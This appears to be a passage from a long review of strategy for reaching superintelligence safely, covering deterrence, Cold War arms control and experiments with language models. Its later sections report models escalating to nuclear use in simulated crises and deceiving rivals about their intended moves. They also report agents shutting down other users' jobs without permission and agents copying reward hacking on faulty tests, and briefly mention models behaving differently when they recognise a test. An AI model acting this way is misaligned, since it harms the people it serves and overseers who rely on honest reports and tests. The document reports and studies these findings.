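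Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already close to this situation because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and disrupt. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and opening AI projects to inspection. If the threat worked, it would delay superintelligence without a treaty, and states could use the time to develop it more safely.

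The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had second-strike capability. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects to the comparison because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

### Where the threat could fail

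MAIM requires each state to know when its rival has gone too far. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that intelligence about AI would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that no obvious line separates safe progress from dangerous progress. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that a state that was ahead could expand its computing power a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Delaney also collects replies to the critics, drawing partly on a response by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja.

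One reply is that vague threats can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if there were no such risk. Small attacks could also show the leading country where the limits are. A cyberattack on a training run, for example, would warn Washington that Beijing was alarmed and leave time to negotiate. These points are reasonable, but a rival has to detect an advance before it can respond. NATO can see an aircraft on radar, while an important AI discovery might exist only in a few files, and if progress were fast enough, the rival might not find out in time.

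Sabotage could also fail. Mazarr and his colleagues think that neither country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons. Developers could move into bunkers or spread their training across many places. Delaney replies that computing power is still quite concentrated, and that moving it would take time, which the rival could use to catch up. A saboteur could also plant hidden flaws in an American model, or claim to have done so, and the claim alone might be enough to stop the armed forces from trusting it. As a last resort, China could explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States to damage electronics across the country. That might well delay an AI project, but it would also knock out much of the power grid, and Washington would be unlikely to treat it as a limited attack.

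The threat of attack could even make the leading state hurry. According to Mazarr, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the attack. He expects each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder is meant to leave room for restraint, but in a crisis the two sides might disagree about which rung they were on. An attack meant to stop a training run could also shut down computers that hospitals or the armed forces depended on.

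Remote data centres would reduce that problem. Delaney also suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, so that rivals can see what they are doing and stop them without missiles. But weak security would let in thieves as well as saboteurs. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and it would be hard to let Chinese intelligence in while keeping everyone else out.

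Delaney gives rough estimates for the case in which the United States leads. There is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down is about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). On these figures, a government that relied on MAIM would face about two dangerous confrontations for every three successes. The estimates are only guesses, but they would have to be much more favourable for the plan to look safe.

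### Fearon on disarming a nuclear power

The arguments for racing and for sabotage are both much weaker if superintelligence can't overcome nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it probably can't. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He accepts that such a system might greatly improve an economy or a conventional army, but doubts that it would let its owner conquer a country that has a well-designed nuclear force.

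A disarming first strike would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at almost the same time. AI could help find them, but the attack would still depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as planned, and nobody could test it beforehand. Suppose a country had 100 such targets and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent for each target, it would be about 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of retaliation.

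The chances would not really be independent, because one flaw in a command system might disable many weapons together. Fearon takes this possibility seriously, but he thinks defenders could guard against it by isolating their systems from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. He also expects a computer attack on communications to work only for a while, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

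A perfect missile defence looks even harder. Missiles can change course at random, and decoys can overwhelm tracking sensors. A country could also avoid missiles altogether by smuggling a bomb into a port or sending it in an underwater drone. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon notes that if AI could detect submarines throughout the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines into large inland lakes.

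He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it too dangerous.

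Fearon's argument also counts against a protector that would impose peace by force. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be able to disarm a nuclear power safely. If Fearon is right, the superintelligence would have to persuade the country to disarm or accept some risk of losing cities.

Fearon concedes that a machine able to control people's minds would defeat most of the defences he describes, although he considers this far-fetched. Some of the countermeasures are also alarming. Bombs hidden in foreign cities might preserve deterrence, but they would be difficult to guard, and missiles that need no contact after launch can't be called back. New defences would also take time to build, and a very fast change in AI might not leave a country enough. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, and compare people guessing at a superintelligence's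 methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives a government little reason to think that a disarming strike would work, and Fearon's doubts are strong enough that a cautious leader should not attempt one.

### Mueller on belief

Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to become safe from nuclear retaliation might attack to prevent it, even if it did not expect an easy victory. In 1941, Japan's leaders chose war against a much stronger United States partly because they thought peace on the available terms would be worse.

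Mueller does not think that such an attack is inevitable. War requires both a motive and a decision that attacking is worth the risk, and leaders usually avoid large risks that they recognise. He expects open war between great powers to be the easiest attack to deter. Small, secret attacks worry him more, because the attacker may hope to remain unidentified. China might also prefer to let the United States go first and then copy the results, in which case sabotage would damage the research China wanted to steal.

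He considers three ways to discourage an attack:

- **Make it likely to fail.** A state can disperse, hide or harden its AI facilities. This is expensive, slows its own work and leaves attackers free to look for whatever remains exposed.
- **Threaten retaliation.** Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return may achieve little, because a country that is far behind has less to lose. A threat to do more than that may not be believable.
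- **Make peace more attractive.** A leading state could share technology, open its projects to view or leave some of them vulnerable. The rival would have to believe that these arrangements would last.

These approaches sometimes conflict. A state can't make its data centres very hard to attack and also reassure its rival by leaving them exposed. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion but also help it attack. Mueller still finds several measures that interfere little with the other approaches, such as backup facilities and better ways to identify an attacker.

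Fearon's simplest advice is for the leading country to stop exaggerating what AGI would do for its armed forces. That would take little effort, but the government doesn't control what companies and investors say. They gain from promising that AI will transform everything, and foreign intelligence agencies have to decide whether to believe them. Fearon's argument could reduce the danger if governments on both sides accepted it, but a government would benefit much less if it accepted the argument privately while its officials talked of permanent dominance.

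### The American monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. This period is the closest there has been to a test of the idea that a leading country can use its advantage to make the world safe. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it could build a bomb. The American government made no such threat. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and a war would have left the large Soviet army free to overrun much of Europe.

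The American nuclear monopoly did not give Washington control of events either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite having no bomb. It then built one, with help from spies, much sooner than many Americans expected. In July 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. A government planning to use a lead in AI to work on safety should therefore doubt its estimate of how long the lead will last.

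A lead in AI could be more or less durable than the American lead in nuclear weapons was in the 1940s. Recursive self-improvement could widen a lead in AI, whereas an atomic bomb doesn't help its owner design a better one. But a country could use a stolen AI model sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviets stole American designs but still had to build reactors and make plutonium. A spy could copy a finished AI model in hours, and the spy's country could run it if it had enough chips.

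The United States tried to negotiate international control of nuclear weapons while it was still the only country that had them. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work from the uranium mines onward. Countries that cheated would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would accept the other's order, and the plan failed. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, which probably made agreement harder.

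Fearon's commitment problem describes much of the dispute over the Baruch Plan in 1946. The Soviets could not be sure that the Americans would disarm later, and the Americans could not be sure that the Soviets would accept inspections once the American bombs were gone. Stalin probably wanted his own bomb in any case. A country that promised to share a superintelligence after building it would be in the same position as the United States was then, but with a larger advantage, and others would have even less reason to believe it. Chips might be easier to control than uranium, because few factories can make the best ones. But AI has more commercial value than nuclear technology had in 1946, and companies would resist giving it to an international body.

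### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961, with better satellite photographs, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead. The United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in 1962 the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for its weakness.

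Rendall and colleagues observe that groups with inside information and an interest in competition have often exaggerated foreign threats, and they see a similar risk in talk of an AI race with China. The missile gap supports Kreps's hope that better information can correct such fears, but it also shows that the correction may come too late to stop a build-up that already has supporters and funding.

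AI is harder to observe than missiles, because a satellite photograph can't show whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. An AI gap, real or not, could therefore frighten governments for longer than the missile gap did.

### False alarms and the Soviet dead hand

Nuclear warning systems have a worrying record of false alarms. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. In June 1980, a faulty chip that cost 46 cents made the computers show missiles that did not exist. Both times, officers checked other sensors and found no attack.

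In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles and he didn't fully trust the new system. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. That November, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, although historians disagree about how close it came to causing a war.

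Better AI might have recognised the sunlight, but even an excellent warning system can produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are very rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a system catches every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is real is only about 1 per cent. If false alarms were ten times rarer, it would be about 9 per cent. The chance would be higher during a crisis, when an attack is more likely, but the alarm would still need checking.

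Petrov's doubt was valuable because the warning system was wrong. Officers would have less reason to doubt a more accurate system, and less practice at doing so. This is a reason to use AI as a second check on warnings, especially if it relies on different sensors, rather than to let it act on them.

The Soviet dead hand, also known as Perimeter, entered service in the mid-1980s. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis, after which it looked for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether it could still reach the military high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit orders to fire the remaining missiles. The Soviets had considered a fully automatic version but left the final step to people.

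Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who know their country can retaliate after they are dead have less reason to launch missiles at the first uncertain warning. That is the best historical argument for automating part of a nuclear system. But the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack, and an error in a crisis could have been disastrous.

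A superintelligent protector would lack almost all the features that made Perimeter tolerable. Perimeter was normally off, did one job and still needed officers to act, whereas a protector would run all the time, handle situations its designers had not foreseen and perhaps overrule the officers in the bunker. Rendall and colleagues also worry that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. These states would most fear a surprise attack and might have the least money to test their systems.

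### The treaties that worked

Agreements have the best record, though they took a long time. In 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one, which protected each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

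These treaties did not depend on trust, because satellites and inspectors could count missiles and launchers, and hiding a few extra ones would not have let either side win a war. By the 1970s, unlike in 1946, the two countries also had roughly comparable forces, so neither was asking the other to accept permanent weakness.

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, shows the danger of a treaty without inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Laboratories can make vaccines and weapons with much of the same equipment, and the treaty gave nobody the right to check which they were making.

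AI resembles both cases. Large collections of advanced chips are somewhat like missiles, because inspectors can find and count them. Algorithms and small models are more like biological research. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a treaty that counts chips may work for some years and then become less useful. It would provide time, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did until the United States left it in 2002.

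Another kind of cooperation might last longer. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted a rogue officer on the other side to start a war. Rendall and colleagues likewise suggest sharing alignment methods, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes an AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to its owner's armed forces, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. It would still be worth sharing methods that mainly prevent accidents.

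The superpowers also had decades to learn from their mistakes, and the first major arms treaties came after the crises over Berlin and Cuba. A first failure with superintelligence might leave nobody able to negotiate a treaty afterward.

### Alternatives to racing and sabotage

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would watch each other's progress closely and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Most importantly, they would make their societies harder to damage, with better cybersecurity, dispersed data centres and plans to keep essential services running after an attack.

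Mazarr accepts that the promises would mean little on their own. Resilience would make them somewhat more credible, because an attack that would probably fail is less tempting. But well-protected data centres would also make it safer for a country to race, and Delaney lists hardening them among the policies for people who prefer an American race to MAIM, so China would have to trust that the protection was for defence.

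Mazarr's plan also assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country would gain total power in a single moment. The assumption seems right for factories, armies and medicine, where new ideas take time to put into use. It is less certain for AI research, which has sped up considerably in 2026.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies even more on resilience. It recommends that the United States protect its AI industry from attack and prepare to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. This borrows the Cold War idea that a country able to survive a first strike has less need to make one. Similarly, a country that could survive coming second in AI would have less reason to panic. But it would have to build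 defences against weapons that do not exist yet, and if any developer lost control of its AI, that could still harm everyone.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, countries would agree to make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and accept "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat to destroy computing power resembles MAIM, but it would support rules that both sides had already agreed on, which should make violations easier to recognise. Sharing the research would also reduce the initial lead of any country that cheated, although it would help anyone outside the agreement as well.

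In September 2026, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* set out "Freedom of Action", a strategy for avoiding choosing too early. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), the United States should spend money now on abilities useful in many possible futures, including AI safety research, tools for verifying agreements, security agencies that understand AI and emergency plans.

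The paper describes seven strategies that the United States might eventually need. Three assume that people can live alongside advanced AI: the country could dominate its development, build it jointly with a group that includes China, or prepare society while coordinating informally. Three others aim to prevent advanced AI or survive it: a worldwide moratorium, a policy of halting American work and destroying foreign programmes if necessary, and protected settlements in case everything else fails. The last is to speed up development and rely on competition to produce safety.

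The choice among them would depend on five uncertainties:

- how soon AI becomes too dangerous to justify its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can cooperate to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive advantage
- whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme

Keeping options open is sensible when nobody knows the answers. Verification tools would help with a moratorium or a joint project, and stronger infrastructure would be useful under almost any plan. But some options undermine others. If China saw the United States preparing to destroy foreign AI programmes, it would be less likely to join an American project, and might start hiding its own work. A government also cannot stay undecided indefinitely, because an agreement has to be reached before one side is too far ahead to want it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American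 policy is closest to acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

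## Experiments with AI in simulated crises, mediation and shared management

Nobody can test a superintelligence in a real nuclear crisis, but researchers can put today's AI into simulated ones and see whether it tries to de-escalate or turns to more powerful weapons. They have also tested how well AI helps people agree, and whether one AI manages a shared resource better than several AIs working for different users.

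### Simulated nuclear crises

Most of the players in these simulations are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave models control of invented countries in a wargame, a simulated conflict. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most of those models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

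In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran much longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more warheads (1,944 to 347) but a weaker army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

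On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced its own intended move, and then chose its actual one. It could lie in the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and each had 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and the last ten ranged from nuclear warnings to an attack on the rival's capital and cities.

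The seven scenarios included a race for minerals, a test of an alliance and a threat to overthrow the government. Some games could last 40 turns, while others had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached or exceeded a given level of escalation.

| Model | Limited nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war |
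|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may overstate how often the models used the weapons, because two of the options above that level were only threats. Even so, the models treated small nuclear strikes as a fairly ordinary way to pressure a rival. These threats and strikes did not work very well, since the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a move at any nuclear level.

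No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model chose was the return to starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it had a deadline. In its six games without one, it reached limited nuclear use once and lost every game against another model. In its eight games with a deadline, it reached limited nuclear use every time and won six. A government that tested GPT-5.2 as a crisis adviser only in exercises without a deadline would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and learned little about the advice it might give under one.

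Two of the three strategic nuclear wars were accidents. Payne's rules gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of smaller nuclear strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose such a war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which it expected to be attacked. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises how the study designed and interpreted this rule. One objection is that accidents in the game can only escalate the conflict, whereas in reality an order to attack might also fail to arrive.

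The accidents still illustrate a real danger. If each nuclear-level move carries a 10 per cent risk of an accident, ten such moves carry a 65 per cent chance of at least one. A machine that would never choose to destroy a city could therefore still destroy one by accident if it regularly operated one or two steps short of that.

### What the games reward

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. The side that made the more forceful move gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two moves was larger. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Making a concession therefore meant losing territory without getting any benefit in return, such as trade or a lasting treaty, so it is not very surprising that no model made one. Some of the scenarios also strongly encouraged an attack. The instructions for one stated that the side that struck first would probably survive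 and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation".

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game and got a different result. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players ran two nuclear powers with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

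The experiment ran each version only a few times and also let the players write their own moves instead of picking from a list, so it doesn't settle the cause. But the result is worrying for anyone who wants AI to manage an arsenal, because a government would almost certainly give such a system an objective, and "settle this dispute on our terms" would be a fairly normal one.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to their training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about how leaders calm a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on the 2024 study of invented countries, suspects something similar. She compared the models to Curtis LeMay, an American general famous for aggressive views on nuclear weapons, in remarks reported by The Decoder. The training text and the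 objective could both matter, since a model might learn aggressive habits from books and show them only when it has something to win. League and Dawson propose testing this with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing only the objective and the way players choose their moves. The test would be cheap, and it seems odd to draw strong conclusions about the models' character before anyone has run it.

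### One model, three results

Two other studies also used GPT-5.2, and the results are very hard to reconcile if a model has a fixed attitude to nuclear weapons.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Half of the scenarios concerned a crisis or war, and the model had to recommend one of five courses of action, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of these answers depending on the model.

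In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country competing with a rival for an imaginary resource. The rival had conventional forces but no nuclear weapons. The country could win at once by launching a nuclear weapon, and the rival could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when its side was already winning comfortably.

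The same model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers in one study, reached nuclear use in 64 per cent of games in another, and launched almost every time in a third study. The percentages measure different things, because a model has many chances to escalate during a game but only one when it answers a single question. The settings were also very different. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation about a situation that experts had tried to make realistic.

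Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. With its side already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When an added sentence told it to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. When the prompt stayed in English but the sentence told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. We would not expect a competent human adviser to change a recommendation about nuclear war because of such a sentence.

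In the original English runs, Claude launched in only 1 of the 13 cases where its stated reasoning used moral terms, compared with 11 of the 17 where it didn't. It used moral terms much more often when it reasoned in Japanese. These results don't prove that the moral thoughts caused the restraint, since the model produces its reasons and its decision together.

The models often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference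 may be sensible, because the two countries have different forces and policies.

A model may also act differently because it recognises that nothing is at stake. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model that refuses the direct question but launches a strike in the game may therefore seem more dangerous than it is. A model that recognised a safety test might also behave better than it would in a real crisis. None of these studies measured how often that happened.

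### Comparison with human players

Alarming results from AI players would mean less if people did the same things in the same games. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues used human players, so their work can't show whether AI is more or less warlike than people.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of students at American universities had received in four exercises. Three were international crises, over the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and one was a wildfire in the United States. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

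Each decision offered three to six options, so guessing at random would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and by the second round the models did about as well as that. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the exercises went on. The comparison covers only 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, and another group of students might have disagreed with the first group as much as the models did. The results are a reason to be wary of using models to stand in for human leaders, but they give little evidence about whose choices were better.

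### AI as mediator and negotiator

The results are more encouraging when AI helps people who want to agree. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write their opinions on a political question, and one language model drafts statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. The participants then criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it.

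In a large British study, participants rated an AI mediator's statements above those of human mediators, according to *Habermolt* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements, a modest advantage given that 50 per cent would be a tie. The AI has a larger advantage in scale, because it can read thousands of opinions and a human mediator can't. *Habermolt* argues that the participants are now the bottleneck, since they still have to read, write and come back, and it explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them.

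The Habermas Machine looks for "common ground", which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Diplomats also produce such statements, and they can be useful. But participants in the British study didn't have to give anything up when they endorsed a statement, while a state that signs an arms treaty has to destroy weapons and hope that its rival does the same. The machine also doesn't supply facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed. Two governments that disagree about who would win a war need facts, some of which each side is hiding.

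Payne's games give an idea of what an AI mediator would face if AI also advised the governments on either side. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, which built trust. In its more severe moves, it went further than it had announced 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust. A mediator that took such a player at its word would help it deceive the other side.

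Jensen and colleagues tested arms control more directly, asking the models whether a state should cooperate with agreements to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. Gemini and the Chinese model GLM declined about 70 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56 per cent of its answers. However, the models could answer only yes or no. When the researchers repeated a few of the questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on conditions, as a competent diplomat probably would. This suggests that today's models can identify a reasonable offer, but it doesn't show that they could get a suspicious government to accept one.

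### One shared manager or one agent for each user

The case for a single protector assumes that one machine would manage shared dangers better than many machines serving rival owners. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested a much smaller version of this idea. Several users wanted different things from the same limited resource, and either one AI agent, the coordinator, served all of them or each user had a separate agent. In most trials with separate agents, the agents could message each other. The researchers used up to five leading models and 77 scenarios across four settings.

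In one setting, between 4 and 16 scientists shared a computing budget too small for all their work. The coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could exchange messages and 7 per cent when they could not. The coordinator's lead was much smaller when programmers shared a system for approving software changes, where it achieved 92 per cent and the separate agents achieved 81 per cent.

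In larger teams, most agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models instead acted too freely, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per trial. Yet the group usually did better in trials with such interference.

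That last finding complicates applying the experiment to states. If an American system shut down a Chinese weapons laboratory because the world would be safer without it, the total score might well improve, but China would still regard the shutdown as an attack. Group scores don't reflect this because they add up everyone's results without measuring whether each user agreed to the arrangement.

Communication did not always help. In a setting where agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded for 81 per cent of patients when they could only read shared notes, and for about 70 per cent when they could also send messages. A clear set of rules helped most. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to find urgent patients a place the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams then succeeded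 95 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the original coordinator. In the computing experiment, the Claude teams of four or eight also beat the coordinator once they had an extra agent to direct them and rank jobs by value.

The experiments therefore support coordination more than they support a single manager. Separate agents with good common rules sometimes did better than one agent in charge of everything, which is mildly encouraging for people who prefer treaties to a protector. But the users had no weapons and no reason to lie about what they needed, and nobody could refuse to take part. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that a team leader may not be available when systems belonging to different people meet by chance, as rival military systems probably would.

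Giving every agent the same information can also cause problems. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents and 240 people chose between roads after a shared warning. The agents tended to respond alike, so they kept avoiding the emptier road. More than half of the people had average travel times under 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. This is a small piece of evidence for Kreps's own warning that governments sharing a forecasting system could all make the same mistake.

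### Teams in which nobody is responsible

A superintelligent system that managed a country's arsenal, power grid and laboratories would probably divide the work among many copies of a model, as companies already do with large tasks. It could then have the weaknesses of a team even if every copy had the same goals.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams made from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent everyone else home at $500 each, the average would be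 $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to risk to save money.

Teams of a manager and eight programmers missed many more cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. It was 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 5 points lower with the older Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the order was different, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The gap between teams and single agents therefore did not consistently grow or shrink with capability.

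In the sepsis task, teams did worse mainly because of what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Team members did their own part of the program but were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, or to fix it when they noticed that it was missing patients. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

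Asking the agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before the work began. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. Human organisations with dangerous equipment do much the same. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. A safety lead also concentrates authority, so if that agent has the wrong goals, the rest of the team may be unable to stop it.

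### Cheating that spreads

Bad behaviour can also pass from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct answer could pass. They could honestly fail the test or report that it was broken, or they could cheat, against the instructions, by writing code that produced whatever output the test required.

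When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, the agents could see a record of their colleagues' work. When the record showed that a colleague had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94 per cent of those who saw it cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated.

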